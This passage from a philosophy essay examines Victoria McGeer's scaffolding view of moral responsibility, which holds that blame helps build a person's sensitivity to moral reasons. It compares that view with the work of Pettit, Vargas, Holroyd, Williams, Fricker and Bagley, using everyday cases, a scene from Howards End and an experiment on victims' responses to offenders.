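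The analogy with language works better for some moral reasons than for others. Other people's reactions can show you that you misjudged a joke, but the malicious stranger hardly needed to be told that stamping on your hand hurts. To help him, their reactions must make your pain matter to him when he decides what to do. McGeer's phrase "recognise and respond" covers both noticing a reason and giving it weight, but the analogy mostly supports the first.

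Jefferson and Sifferd (2023) group McGeer with other "ecological" theorists, who think our moral capacities depend on our surroundings. One of them, Manuel Vargas, holds that the social environment affects which moral considerations stand out to us and which reasons we are sensitive to. It is less clear how much of a person's moral sensitivity would survive years without feedback from other people. That is an empirical question, and McGeer bases her argument that we need social feedback on the nature of moral norms, not on studies of isolated people.

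### How little the agent needs

This skill depends partly on other people, and McGeer means to set a modest requirement for what the agent herself must contribute. The agent must have a "susceptibility to the scaffolding power of reactive attitudes" and experience those attitudes as moral address, that is, as moral demands that call for an answer. McGeer says that an agent needs nothing more, and *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*, a critical article from 2023, likewise describes McGeer as requiring "only" this susceptibility.

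A person meets the condition if other people's resentment or gratitude can make her more sensitive to moral reasons, and can do so because she understands what they are asking of her. Their resentment doesn't have to succeed every time. Both parts of this condition matter. A dog may stop chewing shoes because it has learned to fear an angry voice, but the anger presumably hasn't made it see that it owed its owner better treatment. McGeer leaves the question of what makes people susceptible in this way to a fuller psychological account, though she expects ordinary human emotions to be a large part of the answer.

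On the dispositional analysis, we could blame the friend who stayed on her sofa only if she was already set to respond to her promise that very afternoon, which made her failure to respond puzzling. On McGeer's account, we need to think only that she can become more sensitive to promises like this one, partly through your being angry with her afterwards. Her failure then need not be a glitch, and may just show that she is less sensitive to what she owes her friends than she could be, much as a missed chord may show that a pianist needs more practice.

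This avoids the hard problem by weakening its first step, but Wallace's worry about fairness returns if your friend's ability was so weak that she really could not have come. We would then be blaming her for not using an ability she had yet to develop. If she could have come, we still want to know why she didn't. McGeer responds partly by revising what it is to deserve blame, and partly, in her work with Pettit, by arguing that people who say "you could have done otherwise" are doing more than describing the past. The skill model makes these responses possible but doesn't resolve these difficulties without them.

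### Does blame presuppose what it produces?

McGeer takes the word "proleptic" from Bernard Williams and uses it for attitudes that help to bring about what they presuppose. This sounds circular. If blame presupposes that someone has the capacity of a responsible agent, it seems unable to help give her that capacity. Either she already had it, so blame could not have produced it, or she lacked it, and blaming her was a mistake.

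McGeer replies that the view seems paradoxical only to someone who isn't thinking of capacities as skills. Her reply is easiest to follow if we distinguish the agent's ability to become more responsive to reasons through being blamed from her actual sensitivity to reasons, such as how readily she notices that a promise matters and how reliably she keeps it. Blame presupposes the first and builds the second. This is no more circular than a piano teacher presupposing that her pupil can learn while helping him become able to play.

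The separation isn't complete, because an agent who takes blame as moral address must already have some idea of a moral demand, which a complete beginner would lack. But a small child may begin with a vague sense that her parents are displeased and gradually come to see that they expected something of her, with each step making the next one easier. Strawson's remark that rehearsals turn into true performances fits this well. The process has to start from something that isn't yet moral understanding, and the emotional ties between children and their caregivers are probably a large part of it.

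A more awkward consequence is that McGeer's main thesis becomes less striking. If susceptibility is all that makes someone a responsible agent, and blame builds something else, then blame doesn't help to make responsible agents. It makes people who are already responsible better at responding to reasons, which is still a good thing to do.

A defender of the scaffolding view could reply that the capacity consists of the agent's own susceptibility to blame together with the skill that other people help her maintain. The defender could also argue that susceptibility itself needs upkeep. Someone whom nobody has taken to task for twenty years might come to hear resentment as mere hostility and no longer as a demand that she could answer. In that case blame would help to sustain the susceptibility it presupposes. This is not circular, because blame would not have to create that susceptibility from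 nothing. But the claim is empirical, and the analogy with skills can make it plausible without showing that it is true.

### One more disposition?

A new dispositionalist might doubt that there is any disagreement here, since susceptibility sounds like a disposition. We can give it the same kind of counterfactual analysis, on which a person is susceptible if her make-up is such that, in most situations where others blame her and she takes it as moral address, she would become more sensitive to the reasons she ignored. This is a disposition to acquire a further disposition, and such dispositions are common. Because of its structure, an unmagnetized iron nail can become a magnet if you stroke it with one.

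McGeer has little reason to resist the redescription. She calls her account of capacities "constructivist" rather than straightforwardly realist, but she concedes that the label is a bit misleading, since she doesn't deny that objective features of the agent underlie the skill. In a note to *Scaffolding Agency*, she allows that her theory might be a variant of the indicative view. The summary of her companion paper, *Intelligent Capacities*, promises a more radical account of the "distinctive dispositional nature" of these capacities, which suggests that her theory still relies on dispositions.

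Ryle also calls knowing how to do something a disposition, though not a "single-track" one. A glass shows its brittleness in more or less one way, by breaking. A good marksman shows his skill by hitting the target when the wind gets up, but also by checking his breathing before he fires and by telling his neighbour what allowance to make. We can't tell from one bull's eye whether he was skilful or lucky, so we have to look at his other shots and at what he says about them. A counterfactual analysis of marksmanship would be long and untidy, but nothing in Ryle suggests that it would be the wrong kind of analysis.

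A skilled person seems special because she can correct what she does when she sees that something was wrong with it. Growth with use and decay without it don't set skills apart, since muscles have both and aren't intelligent. Philosophers disagree about how distinctive this ability to self-correct is. Pavese (2026), in *Skill*, holds that skills are a natural kind, separate from habits, instincts and talents, and that they were Ryle's real subject. Huffermann, in *Correcting Ryle’s Mistake*, thinks that Ryle underrated the intelligence of habits but was right to place them on a continuum from dispositions in general to knowing how. McGeer can accept either view, because her theory doesn't need a sharp boundary around skills as long as people respond to moral reasons in a way that involves learning from criticism.

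The dispositionalist can therefore call this ability a disposition, but there is still a disagreement about which disposition matters for responsibility and when we should expect it to show. In the hard problem, your friend's disposition was supposed to show on the afternoon of the promise, so her staying at home was an exception that needed explaining. The disposition McGeer cares about shows later, when you tell your friend what you think of her, so staying at home is not an exception to it. This difference gives the people who blame an active role, which they would not have if they were only detecting a finished capacity.

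But treating susceptibility as a disposition can raise the hard problem again. Suppose you tell your friend how angry you are, and she shrugs it off, though she understands you perfectly and nothing prevents her from taking it to heart. If she is susceptible, she would have been moved in most situations like this one, so we still need to explain why she wasn't moved this time. McGeer can say that your anger about the promise was still appropriate, because it required only that your friend could be moved. Yet people also resent an offender for shrugging off their resentment, and this second complaint, like the first, is about a particular failure on a particular occasion. To account for it, McGeer needs to explain how other people's expectations can affect what someone is able to do at the moment of choice, and not only what she might learn to do later.

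## How do other people's expectations make an agent more responsive to reasons?

McGeer and Pettit argue in *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* that a person can respond to a reason directly, by seeing that it applies to her and acting on it, but also with help from people who might judge what she does. Because she cares what they think, their attention can make her more sensitive to the reason, even when they are not present.

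### From teachers to judges

McGeer and Pettit start from the fact that people learn about moral reasons from one another. A child who grabs a toy may need somebody to point out that the other child is crying, and that this is a reason to give it back. If she then starts handing her own toys to anyone who cries, somebody has to correct her again. She can learn from these corrections only if she takes them as a sign that she got something wrong. McGeer and Pettit conclude that when we learn reasons from other people, we accept those people as judges of how well we respond to reasons. They call an audience that we accept in this way "authorised".

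It is hard to accept someone as a judge and not care about her verdict. If a colleague you trust thinks you treated a student unfairly, that is some evidence that you did, and you will probably also mind what she thinks for its own sake. So you are likely to take more care over a decision when you expect her to hear about it. McGeer and Pettit count "actual or prospective" audiences, so she need not be watching. An academic who reviews a paper alone and anonymously may read it more carefully because she imagines what the author would say about a lazy review.

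The weakest step is the one from learning to authority. You can learn French from a man whose opinion of you means nothing to you, and plenty of adults stop caring what their first moral teachers think. The step plausibly describes how most people grow up, but it doesn't show that everyone who understands moral reasons must have an audience she cares about. Who belongs to the audience is also unclear. Holroyd, in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, asks whether an authorised audience consists of the people an agent does accept as judges or those she ought to accept. These may be very different people, since some audiences weaken moral sensitivity. *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents* (2025) argues that street gangs and online incel communities have this effect.

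### How an audience can strengthen a reason

An audience also gives people a motive to look good, and someone who tells the truth only to look good is not responding to the reasons for telling it. McGeer and Pettit's account therefore works only if concern for an audience makes people more sensitive to those reasons, rather than just giving them a separate motive to act well.

Two violinists might both play better when other people are in the room. One is playing for a teacher she respects, whose presence makes her listen more closely to her own tuning. The other wants applause, and would play out of tune if the audience loved it. The first would still try to play the right notes. Her teacher helps her notice reasons she already had to play differently.

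Something similar can happen with moral reasons. If you expect to explain a decision to your trusted colleague, you may rehearse the explanation and notice that "I couldn't be bothered to read his essay" sounds bad even to you. You want her to think well of you, but you also accept that she is judging whether you treated the student fairly, so the dependable way to earn her good opinion is to treat him fairly. You can also think she has made a mistake and argue with her, which would make no sense if you wanted only her approval. Most people probably want both to be approved of and to act fairly.

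McGeer and Pettit compare this kind of responsiveness to an immune system. A body that has had measles is ready to fight it again. It is much less prepared for a virus it has never encountered, but it can develop a defence after infection, and we would say that a healthy body has the capacity to fight off both. Similarly, a person may already be sensitive to some reasons and able to become sensitive to others when she needs to. If we considered only the reasons she is primed to notice now, we would underestimate her capacity to respond to reasons.

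The analogy is imperfect, because an immune system can take days to develop a defence, and the patient may become very ill in the meantime. It fits someone who learns from criticism after she has done wrong. To explain what she could have done at the time, McGeer and Pettit need the thought of an audience to affect her much faster, as it does the reviewer at midnight.

### Two ways to reach ninety per cent

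Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of sensitivity can combine. Ruth and Sam have each made a mistake that they could hide by lying to a client. Lying would be convenient, so each will tell the truth only if the reasons against lying move them. If they gave no thought to what anyone else might say, Ruth would tell the truth in 75 out of 100 situations like this one, and Sam in 45. But both know that people whose judgement they accept may hear what they did. Knowing this raises Ruth's figure by a fifth and doubles Sam's, so they both reach 90.

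On McGeer and Pettit's model, Ruth and Sam are equally responsive to reasons in this situation, although Ruth relies mostly on her standing sensitivity and Sam owes half of his responsiveness to an audience. McGeer and Pettit represent such trade-offs with equivalence curves on a graph, with standing sensitivity on one axis and sensitivity to an audience on the other. Each curve joins the combinations that produce the same overall responsiveness, so Ruth and Sam are at different points on the same curve.

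McGeer and Pettit doubt that these lines are straight. If they were, a given loss of standing sensitivity would always take the same amount of audience sensitivity to replace. In the invented example, the audience multiplies Ruth's standing sensitivity by 1.2 and Sam's by 2. If Ruth's standing figure fell by ten points, to 65, her multiplier would have to rise to about 1.38 to keep her at 90. After the same drop, to 35, Sam's would have to rise to about 2.57, an increase roughly three times as large. No multiplier could bring someone with a standing figure of zero up to 90.

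Multiplication is only one possible rule, but zero standing sensitivity is a special case under any rule. If a person with no sensitivity to the reasons against lying could reach 90 with an audience's help, her honesty would come entirely from wanting approval, like the second violinist's playing. So if an audience works only by strengthening existing sensitivity, no curve can reach zero standing sensitivity, and a straight line across the whole graph would be wrong.

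This seems to conflict with the comparison to an immune system, which suggests that an audience can make you sensitive to a reason you had never noticed. The two ideas are compatible if we distinguish sensitivity to one particular reason from sensitivity to moral reasons in general. A friend may alert you to a reason that had no effect on you before, but she can do this only because you already care about reasons of roughly that kind.

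If Ruth and Sam became certain that nobody would ever find out, and stopped imagining what anyone would say, Ruth would drop to 75 and Sam to 45. Two people can therefore be equally fit to be held responsible for a lie told in one setting but deserve very different amounts of trust in another.

### "You can tell the truth"

McGeer and Pettit use a case of truth-telling to explain how one person can strengthen another's responsiveness to reasons by talking to him. Suppose Sam is about to meet a client and starts to waver about telling the truth, and you say, "You can tell the truth." You might be making an estimate based on his past behavior, as a trainer does when she says that a horse can win, but more likely you are urging him on. McGeer and Pettit call such a statement an evocative report, meaning one that the speaker hopes will help bring about what it reports. You let Sam know that you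 expect the truth from him, and you become part of the audience he has in mind when he meets the client.

Sam's ability to tell the truth now depends partly on your having told him that he can. Your encouragement has this effect only if he already has some relevant ability for you to strengthen, so telling him "You can fly" would not work. In the 2019 lecture *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit says that the belief behind such encouragement "is vindicated insofar as you do reliably prove yourself responsive." If Sam lied every time you encouraged him, you would have good reason to stop believing that he can tell the truth.

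Suppose Sam meets the client and lies. Afterwards you tell him, "You could have told the truth." McGeer and Pettit think you are reaffirming an injunction, a demand that Sam attend to his reasons, which he ignored, as well as estimating what he usually does. If you were only making a detached estimate, the hard problem would return. Your "could have" has the same practical force as the "can" you used beforehand.

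If you conclude that someone who lied was unable to tell the truth, you give up on them. In his lecture, Pettit says that when someone fails without an excuse, we might despair of them and conclude that they could not have done better, but we usually treat the failure as contingent and go on regarding them as someone we can exhort. Libertarians think that we can exhort and resent people because they have a special power to do otherwise. Pettit reverses the explanation and says that we ascribe the power because we see people as suited to exhortation and resentment. In his words, "having such freewill is just being exhortable."

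This explains why we say "you could have done otherwise" to Sam in a different tone than we use about a slow racehorse. A jockey urges his horse on too, but the horse doesn't hear this as a demand it ought to meet. The account works less well if Sam asks whether he really could have told the truth yesterday. "I stand by my demand" doesn't answer that question. McGeer and Pettit can add that he was the kind of person whose sensitivity such a demand can strengthen, and that nothing prevented him from responding. But that is again a fact about his dispositions, and it doesn't explain his failure.

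So the injunction cannot solve the problem by removing the glitch. McGeer and Pettit have to deny that a glitch of this kind excuses anyone, and to do that they need a theory of excuses.

### What counts as an excuse

On the scaffolding view, excuses are factors that holding people responsible cannot usually counteract. The man who stepped on your hand because somebody pushed him has an excuse, since expecting your resentment would not have kept him on his feet. But people often overcome laziness, distraction and mild temptation when they expect to answer for what they do. "I was feeling lazy" is therefore a bad excuse for the friend who stayed on her sofa instead of driving you home. The injunction to attend to one's reasons is supposed to counter such failings. If we accepted inattention as an excuse, we would be excusing people from attending to their reasons whenever they failed to do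 so.

This gives McGeer and Pettit a reply to the regress about laziness. Whatever we cite to explain why your friend didn't overcome her laziness, such as a lack of effort, will be another factor that people can usually overcome when others hold them responsible. So none of these factors excuses her, however far the regress goes. We still can't fully explain her failure, but we don't need to explain it fully to blame her. This reply depends entirely on the theory of excuses being right.

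The word "usually" matters in that theory. Your friend stayed at home that afternoon, so holding her responsible did not neutralise her laziness. If we tested only that one occasion, every wrongdoer would have an excuse. We have to test whether expectations can overcome a factor across many people or occasions, and the result depends on which ones we include. Ordinary tiredness is no excuse for breaking a promise, but three nights without sleep may be, and there are many cases in between. Your friend might also be someone whom no expectation could have moved in a state that most people can shake off. Under the test she would have no excuse, but Wallace's worry about fairness would still apply to her.

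Your friend might also protest that nobody told her to keep her promise that day. As Holroyd explains the theory, the injunction can be specific or general, so nobody has to tell her that day if she knows she lives among people who expect one another to keep promises. Pettit likewise says in his lecture that we may tell someone she could have done otherwise even if no one exhorted her beforehand, "not even yourself." This works well for promises, which almost everyone knows about, but less well for a demand that only a few people have begun to make.

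### Does this bring deterrence back?

McGeer and Pettit treat blame as a sanction that enforces the injunction. Holroyd sums up the injunction as "attend to reasons or else", where blaming someone carries out the threat. This view sounds much like that of Strawson's optimist.

One reason to carry out the threat after Sam has lied is deterrence, since people ignore threats that nobody carries out. McGeer and Pettit can give another reason, based on the logic of injunctions. A parent who forbids hitting and then calmly watches one child hit another has in effect withdrawn the rule. Likewise, you can go on demanding honesty from Sam only if you treat his lie as a breach of that demand.

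That seems right, but it doesn't justify much. You could show that the demand still stands by telling Sam quietly that you expected better. Consistency doesn't require you to shout at him or avoid him for a week. If those responses need a justification, we have to look for it in their effects or in what Sam deserves.

A defender could say that the "or else" refers only to other people's opinion of Sam. Your low opinion of Sam's lie is part of judging the lie honestly, unlike a fine, which a judge chooses to add to her verdict on a driver. Strawson sees a close link between demands and resentment, which would support this reply. On this reading, the injunction is more like a warning about how people will see you than a threat to hurt you.

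Blame can also change someone's behavior without making them more responsive to reasons. If Sam tells the truth next time because he dreads your anger, your blame has given him a new motive but has not made him more sensitive to the reasons against lying. The more a sanction works by being unpleasant, the less it supports McGeer and Pettit's claim that an audience influences people through their sensitivity to reasons. To the extent that the scaffolding view relies on blame being unpleasant, then, it relies on deterrence. Holroyd is not persuaded by the part about sanctions and thinks the view can do without it.

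In his lecture, Pettit suggests that other people's expectations work by creating a pledge. Norms such as telling the truth and keeping faith appear in every society because people need to rely on one another. Each person knows that everyone else expects her to follow these norms, so if she doesn't object, her silence counts as a commitment because, in Pettit's words, she "could have said 'Nay', and didn't". When she wavers, others can remind her of what made the commitment attractive, above all that she wanted to be reliable and will be unfaithful if she fails. They don't have to threaten her, because they are appealing to something she already cares about.

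This removes the threat but creates another problem. Silence is a poor sign of commitment if speaking up is dangerous, and Pettit accepts that the pledge must be voluntary. He requires only that most people belong to some group, perhaps small, in which nobody dominates them so much that their silence is forced. A person who lives entirely among people she fears would have made no pledge, though we may still think she ought not to lie to a stranger.

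### Settings that weaken the capacity

McGeer and Pettit mostly describe how other people can increase an agent's sensitivity to reasons, while Manuel Vargas begins from evidence that surroundings can also reduce it. In *Situationism and Moral Responsibility* (2013), he argues that research on situations and automatic behaviour poses a real threat to theories based on reasons-responsiveness. He thinks these theories can largely answer it, but only by giving up some familiar assumptions about responsible agents. In his book *Building Better Beings* (2013), he develops circumstantialism, the view that the capacity that makes someone responsible depends on the agent and her circumstances together.

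One of Vargas's examples is stereotype threat, in which reminding someone of a stereotype about her group causes stress that impairs her performance. He concludes that she can be sensitive to a reason in one setting and much less sensitive to it in another. He also doubts that responsiveness to reasons is a single ability. Noticing that someone is upset, recognising a right and arguing about a duty may take quite different abilities, and a setting can impair one without affecting the others.

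A person's responsiveness therefore has to reach a threshold in each kind of setting, which Vargas sets by looking at the purpose of praise and blame. He thinks these practices are justified as a whole because they cultivate agents who are sensitive to moral considerations. The right threshold is one that serves this purpose at least as well as any other in the actual world. It can't be so demanding that hardly anybody meets it, because we would lose the benefits of holding people responsible.

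McGeer shares this general aim, and Holroyd says she has "heartily endorsed" Vargas's version of it. But Vargas applies it to the whole system of norms, while McGeer also looks at what particular instances of blame do for the person blamed. Vargas is also more willing to depart from common opinion. His *Précis of Building Better Beings* describes revisionism as the idea that a satisfactory theory will conflict with some ordinary commitments about freedom and responsibility.

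### Alfred's shortlist

Holroyd compares the two theories using cases of moral ignorance. In one, Alfred is shortlisting candidates for a philosophy job. Implicit bias, a set of associations he doesn't know he has, makes white men's CVs look especially strong to him, so he draws up a shortlist of white men although other candidates were comparably good. He knows nothing about the risk of bias and is confident he has chosen the best people.

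Vargas thinks people are not yet responsible for decisions like this one. Few know enough about implicit bias or how to reduce it, and blame may make them hostile to the norms we want them to adopt. He thinks this could change before long. In the terms used for the trodden hand, he exempts Alfred, but only for this kind of decision, so Alfred might still be fully responsible for lying to a candidate the same afternoon.

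On the scaffolding view, Alfred may be a responsible agent even here, because other people could make him sensitive to the reasons he missed. Holroyd defends this verdict in several ways. Philosophers who discuss such cases mostly ask how to respond to the ignorant person, and suggest reproach, disappointment or a forgiving kind of moral criticism. They seem to assume that some moral response to him is appropriate. These responses are also about what he failed to do, so they differ from mentioning a reason in the hope that he will notice it next time.

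Holroyd also argues that holding people like Alfred responsible may serve Vargas's own purpose better than exempting them. Czopp, Monteith and Mark found in 2006 that confronting people about bias reduced their later expression of it. In an unpublished study by Holroyd, Scaife and others, blame reduced implicit bias no more than a neutral conversation did, but it didn't increase bias either, and the people blamed expressed stronger intentions to change. These results count against the fear that blame will backfire. They are weaker evidence that blame makes people more sensitive, because the second study found a difference in people's stated intentions but not in their bias.

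Using the evidence to decide between the theories is also harder than Holroyd suggests. If blaming Alfred works, a circumstantialist can lower the threshold and say he was responsible after all. Holroyd acknowledges this but replies that Vargas's account cannot support that verdict because it emphasises how circumstances impair people. But Vargas could change this emphasis without giving up his theory. He has said he sees no reason his account could not adopt McGeer's conception of capacities.

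A further objection, which McGeer made first, is that circumstantialism makes responsibility too rare. In almost any situation we are insensitive to some moral consideration, so we may never be responsible without qualification. Holroyd thinks Vargas can avoid this only by setting a threshold that ignores circumstances, which would abandon his theory. But it seems he could instead set a threshold that most people meet in most ordinary settings and that Alfred doesn't meet when choosing among CVs.

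### Who is in the audience?

The scaffolding view has its own difficulty with circumstances. Holroyd's other case is Bert, a philosopher who writes "he" for people in general at a time when almost everybody does. Only a few feminist thinkers on the margins see anything wrong with it, and Bert has never come across their view. If his audience is the people he can realistically expect to face, they will not make him more sensitive, because they write the same way. His capacity then depends on his surroundings, much as Vargas says it does.

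Holroyd considers including people whom Bert could imagine facing but probably never will, such as those feminist critics. Including them makes Bert a responsible agent, but it is hard to know whom to exclude. If any possible critic counts, almost anyone could become sensitive to almost any reason. Somebody might even have persuaded the court at Autun that it makes no sense to put a rat on trial. We could then no longer learn much from the audience about what a particular person was able to do. A sensible compromise would include only critics whom Bert could have met and would have taken seriously, though whether he is responsible would then again depend on where and when he lived.

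McGeer and Pettit's theory of excuses handles Bert's case better. He can be fit to be held responsible, because he would respond to criticism if he heard it. He can still have an excuse, because the expectation of blame could hardly correct a fault that almost nobody around him recognised. Holroyd reaches a similar position by different reasoning, suggesting that people in Bert's situation may be responsible without being blameworthy. Unlike disappointment, blame may require that Bert should have known better.

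Vargas reserves the phrase "morally responsible" for cases where praise or blame can arise, so part of his disagreement with Holroyd is about words. But whether we exempt Bert or excuse him makes a practical difference. If he is exempt on this subject, we can only inform him or wait for the culture to change. If he has an excuse, his critics can tell him that they are disappointed and expect him to answer, and after that he can no longer plead that nobody told him.

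## What happens between blamer and blamed, and does it improve conduct?

On the scaffolding view, a person may act better because she expects others to judge her. McGeer also describes the exchange that follows their judgment, in which the person answers them and they respond. McGeer thinks resentment develops people's moral capacities only insofar as it is normally part of such an exchange.

### A quarrel over a promise

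In the earlier example, a friend promised to drive you home from hospital but stayed on her sofa. You take a taxi and phone her that evening, angry. You are telling her that she owed you the lift and, on McGeer's account, that you still count her as someone who can keep a promise. McGeer requires only that she understand, perhaps with some help, that you are judging her behaviour by a standard and that she now owes you a fitting reply, even if she doesn't yet see what she did wrong. So your anger should first shift her attention, since before you called she may have thought of the afternoon only as one when she was tired.

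Suppose she admits that she remembered the promise and could have come. She has accepted your account of the afternoon, that she let you down. If she had been telling herself that you wouldn't mind, she has also corrected a mistake. People can admit a fault coldly, but if she also feels remorse, it matters to her that you stood outside the hospital with your bag, wondering where she was. By showing you her remorse, she tells you that she no longer stands by the attitude that kept her at home.

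She then says it won't happen again. You now know what to expect of her, and you will have a stronger complaint if she lets you down a second time. If she is serious, she will also have to think about what went wrong. Perhaps she says yes to every request because refusing is awkward, and needs to learn to refuse the ones she won't carry out.

Finally you forgive her. Strawson says that someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that others could properly resent the attitude she displayed, and repudiates that attitude for the future. To forgive her is to accept that repudiation and give up the resentment. McGeer adds that forgiving someone reaffirms her competence as a moral agent. You can rely on your friend's promises again, which gives her practice in keeping them. Forgiving her before she picked up the phone could hardly have had the same effect. McGeer thinks forgiveness makes sense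 and has its power because it normally comes at the end of such an exchange, in which bystanders often take part.

Wallace would leave forgiveness out of the list of reactive attitudes. He limits the central cases to resentment, indignation and guilt, because each involves the belief that a competent person has violated an expectation. McGeer replies that attitudes can belong together without having the same content. She argues that we direct all the attitudes on Strawson's list at people we can properly make demands of, and that some of these attitudes make sense only as responses to other attitudes on the list.

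McGeer also uses the exchange to argue that resentment is forward-looking. Although it is about something in the past, she thinks it aims at a response, because it tends to last until the offender responds suitably, and we think it should. If the hospital refunded your taxi fare, you would probably still be angry with your friend. McGeer calls this pattern a "call and response structure", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Coleen Macnamara.

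Another possible explanation for the pattern is that you stay angry because you believe your friend still thinks it was fine to leave you stranded, until her remorse shows you that she doesn't. Your anger would then end when she responded, even though it didn't aim at a response. This matters less to McGeer's theory than it may seem to, because blame could develop people's capacities either way.

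### When the accused objects

Your friend might lose her temper instead. She says you have asked her for five lifts since the spring without once checking whether the day suited her, and that she is not your driver. McGeer counts this as the right general kind of reply. Your friend contests your judgement by appealing to a standard of her own, that friends shouldn't take each other for granted, and now you owe her an answer.

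In both versions of the quarrel, your friend is co-reactive because she answers your anger with a reactive attitude of her own. Whether she accepts your complaint with remorse or disputes it with indignation, she shows enough sensitivity to norms for others to draw her into exchanges that enlarge her moral understanding. If she had put the phone on the table and waited for you to finish, she would not have shown that sensitivity that evening.

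Being co-reactive is much easier than being good. McGeer says that responsible agents must be able to live up to the demands that reactive attitudes express, but only in a fairly modest sense. However badly someone has behaved, they can still live up to those demands by justifying or reviewing what they did, arguing about what it meant, or coming to terms with what they owe.

When the blamer and the blamed are both indignant, they rarely satisfy each other. McGeer suspects this is because people have a basic need to agree about the moral significance of what they do to one another. In the best cases, both sides try to work out why the original act gave offence, and the accused makes amends if she owes any. If you blame a friend for leaving you waiting for a ride, you may discover that you have been treating her as a taxi service, and she may come to see that feeling used was a reason to turn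 down your request but not to leave you waiting. In her later paper, McGeer remarks in passing that we need feedback from the people we blame, just as they need it from us. This makes the theory less condescending than the word "scaffolding" suggests, because the person who blames can also learn from the person blamed.

But a quarrel can also end in agreement without anyone learning anything. Your friend may apologise because she hates conflict or is afraid of losing you. If people do need to agree, that need could lead them both to accept a false story. Indignation is also weak evidence of moral sensitivity, since people who are good at manipulating others know how to sound wronged. McGeer can say that faked indignation isn't co-reactivity, but you may not be able to tell the difference.

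### Williams and Fricker on what blame adds

Other philosophers have also thought that blame can help bring about what it presupposes. Bernard Williams reached this idea through a theory of reasons. He held that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from what you already care about. Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, gives the example of bird-watching. You may have a reason to take it up even if you don't want to, provided you would see the point if you paid attention to what it involves and how it would fit with your other interests.

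Williams's theory makes blame puzzling. Suppose your friend cared nothing for promises or for your comfort, so that no amount of clear thinking would have led her to come. On his view she had no reason to come, so telling her that she did seems false.

Williams replied that most people want the respect of people they respect. When you blame your friend, you tell her that she had a reason to come, which may not have been true in a direct sense. But if she respects you, she now has a reason to do what she knows you expect, so what you told her has in a way become true. Williams called this "a proleptic invocation of a reason".

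McGeer and Pettit's idea of an audience whose judgement we accept is related to Williams's view of blame. But in McGeer's theory, your friend already had a reason to come before you blamed her, and blame helps her become better at responding to it. Williams's kind of blame gives her a reason she may have lacked. So on McGeer's account, you can argue over whether she owed you the lift, and either of you can be wrong. The reason Williams describes depends on your expecting something of her and on her wanting your respect, whether or not you were right to expect it.

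The wish for other people's respect has a different role in Miranda Fricker's 2016 paper on the point of blame. As Bagley reports her view, this wish lets blame affect an offender who isn't yet moved by the reason she ignored. She may begin to feel a little sorry, or at least to question what she did, and this brings her nearer to recognising that reason. Fricker and McGeer both think that caring about other people's opinions can help someone see a reason that doesn't depend on those opinions. But Fricker is explaining what blame is for, while McGeer is also explaining what makes someone a responsible agent. In the process Bagley reports, the offender moves towards recognising a reason the blamer already sees, whereas McGeer thinks the blamer may also have something to learn.

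Bagley objects to both accounts. He thinks Williams's mechanism gets people to avoid blame without accepting the reasons for it, as a schoolboy might wear the team colours only because the star quarterback would disapprove if he didn't. Against Fricker, he argues that if sound thinking would have led the offender to the reason anyway, blame is only an incentive to think. If it wouldn't have, blame can change her only by bypassing her reasoning, as a bump on the head might.

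The dilemma leaves out learning. A music teacher who speaks sharply to a pupil may get him to hear a wrong note he couldn't pick out a moment before. She hasn't bribed him, and he now hears for himself what was wrong. McGeer could say that blame works like this, because on her view the ability to respond to reasons is a skill. But Bagley can reply that wanting to educate someone gives you a reason to teach him and doesn't explain why you should be angry with him.

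### A quarrel in *Howards End*

Bagley thinks any account of blame as communication has to explain why blame is hostile. If a friend you blame would agree with you once she thought clearly, you could just help her think. If she would never agree, your anger is wasted and gives her power over you, because her indifference will keep hurting you. Williams called people like her hard cases, and Bagley thinks disappointment, rejection or contempt suits them better than anger.

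His solution comes from a scene in E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret asks her husband, Henry Wilcox, to let her sister Helen spend her last night in England at his first wife's cottage. Henry refuses because Helen has taken a lover, although he was unfaithful to his first wife and Margaret has forgiven him for it. Margaret seizes his hands and demands that he see the connection between his affair and Helen's. At first Henry stammers that the two cases are different. Then he accuses her of trying to blackmail him and walks into the house. Margaret's anger ends there, and the next time they meet she tells him that she is leaving.

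According to Bagley, when Margaret began to speak there was no settled fact about whether Henry's values gave him enough reason to let Helen stay. Henry cares about authority, his family and humane decency, but like most people he has never worked out exactly what these commitments require. Bagley compares them to the word "bald". Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, but whether a man with thinning hair is bald depends on where we draw the line, and we could reasonably draw it in different places. Similarly, Henry has enough reason to let Helen stay on some ways of making his values precise but not on others.

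People often make their values more precise by reacting to a situation and then making sense of their reaction, as an improvising musician finds out what she wants to express by playing. Margaret's anger forces Henry to do this. Bagley suggests that Henry might have really looked at her if the evening light had struck her differently, and that he would have been just as true to his values if he had given in. Margaret has reason to care what Henry says because he might still give in, and reason to be hostile because he might not. Once he has answered, she has no further reason for this kind of anger and can only decide whether to stay with him.

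Your lazy friend is harder to fit into this account, because she seems to know that promises matter. Bagley would say that her laziness raises the question of whether she really cares about you, since if she did, she would presumably have made the effort. He thinks you may be angry with her without believing that her values are unsettled, as long as you can't reasonably rule it out.

Bagley thinks a quarrel settles what the offender values, for better or worse, whereas McGeer thinks it should make the offender more sensitive to moral reasons. Henry is co-reactive by McGeer's standard, since he answers Margaret by appealing to a norm against blackmail. But he learns nothing from her, and by the end he seems more firmly attached to the worst part of himself. Bagley can still say that Margaret's anger was appropriate. McGeer can too, if its appropriateness depends only on Henry's capacity, but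 his failure to learn fits poorly with her theory that blame develops people's capacities.

I think Bagley explains the anger better. If you only wanted to make your friend better at keeping promises, a patient talk the next day might do just as well. McGeer can answer that anger shows your friend how seriously you take the promise, but a calm and very serious talk would show that too. But Bagley's account gives us no reason to expect that blame will usually do people good, and McGeer's theory depends on it doing so fairly often.

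### What victims want from offenders

McGeer has helped to test part of her account. *Get the Message* (Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, 2014) reports three studies of how satisfied victims feel after they punish someone. Princeton University's *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014) describes one of these experiments. Princeton undergraduates had two minutes to solve anagrams and earned ten cents for each. They believed they had a human partner, but the partner was a computer program that always solved one fewer than they did and then asked for all of the joint earnings. Participants generally proposed a roughly even split. The experimenters averaged the two proposals, so someone who proposed half would have received about a quarter of the money despite solving more anagrams.

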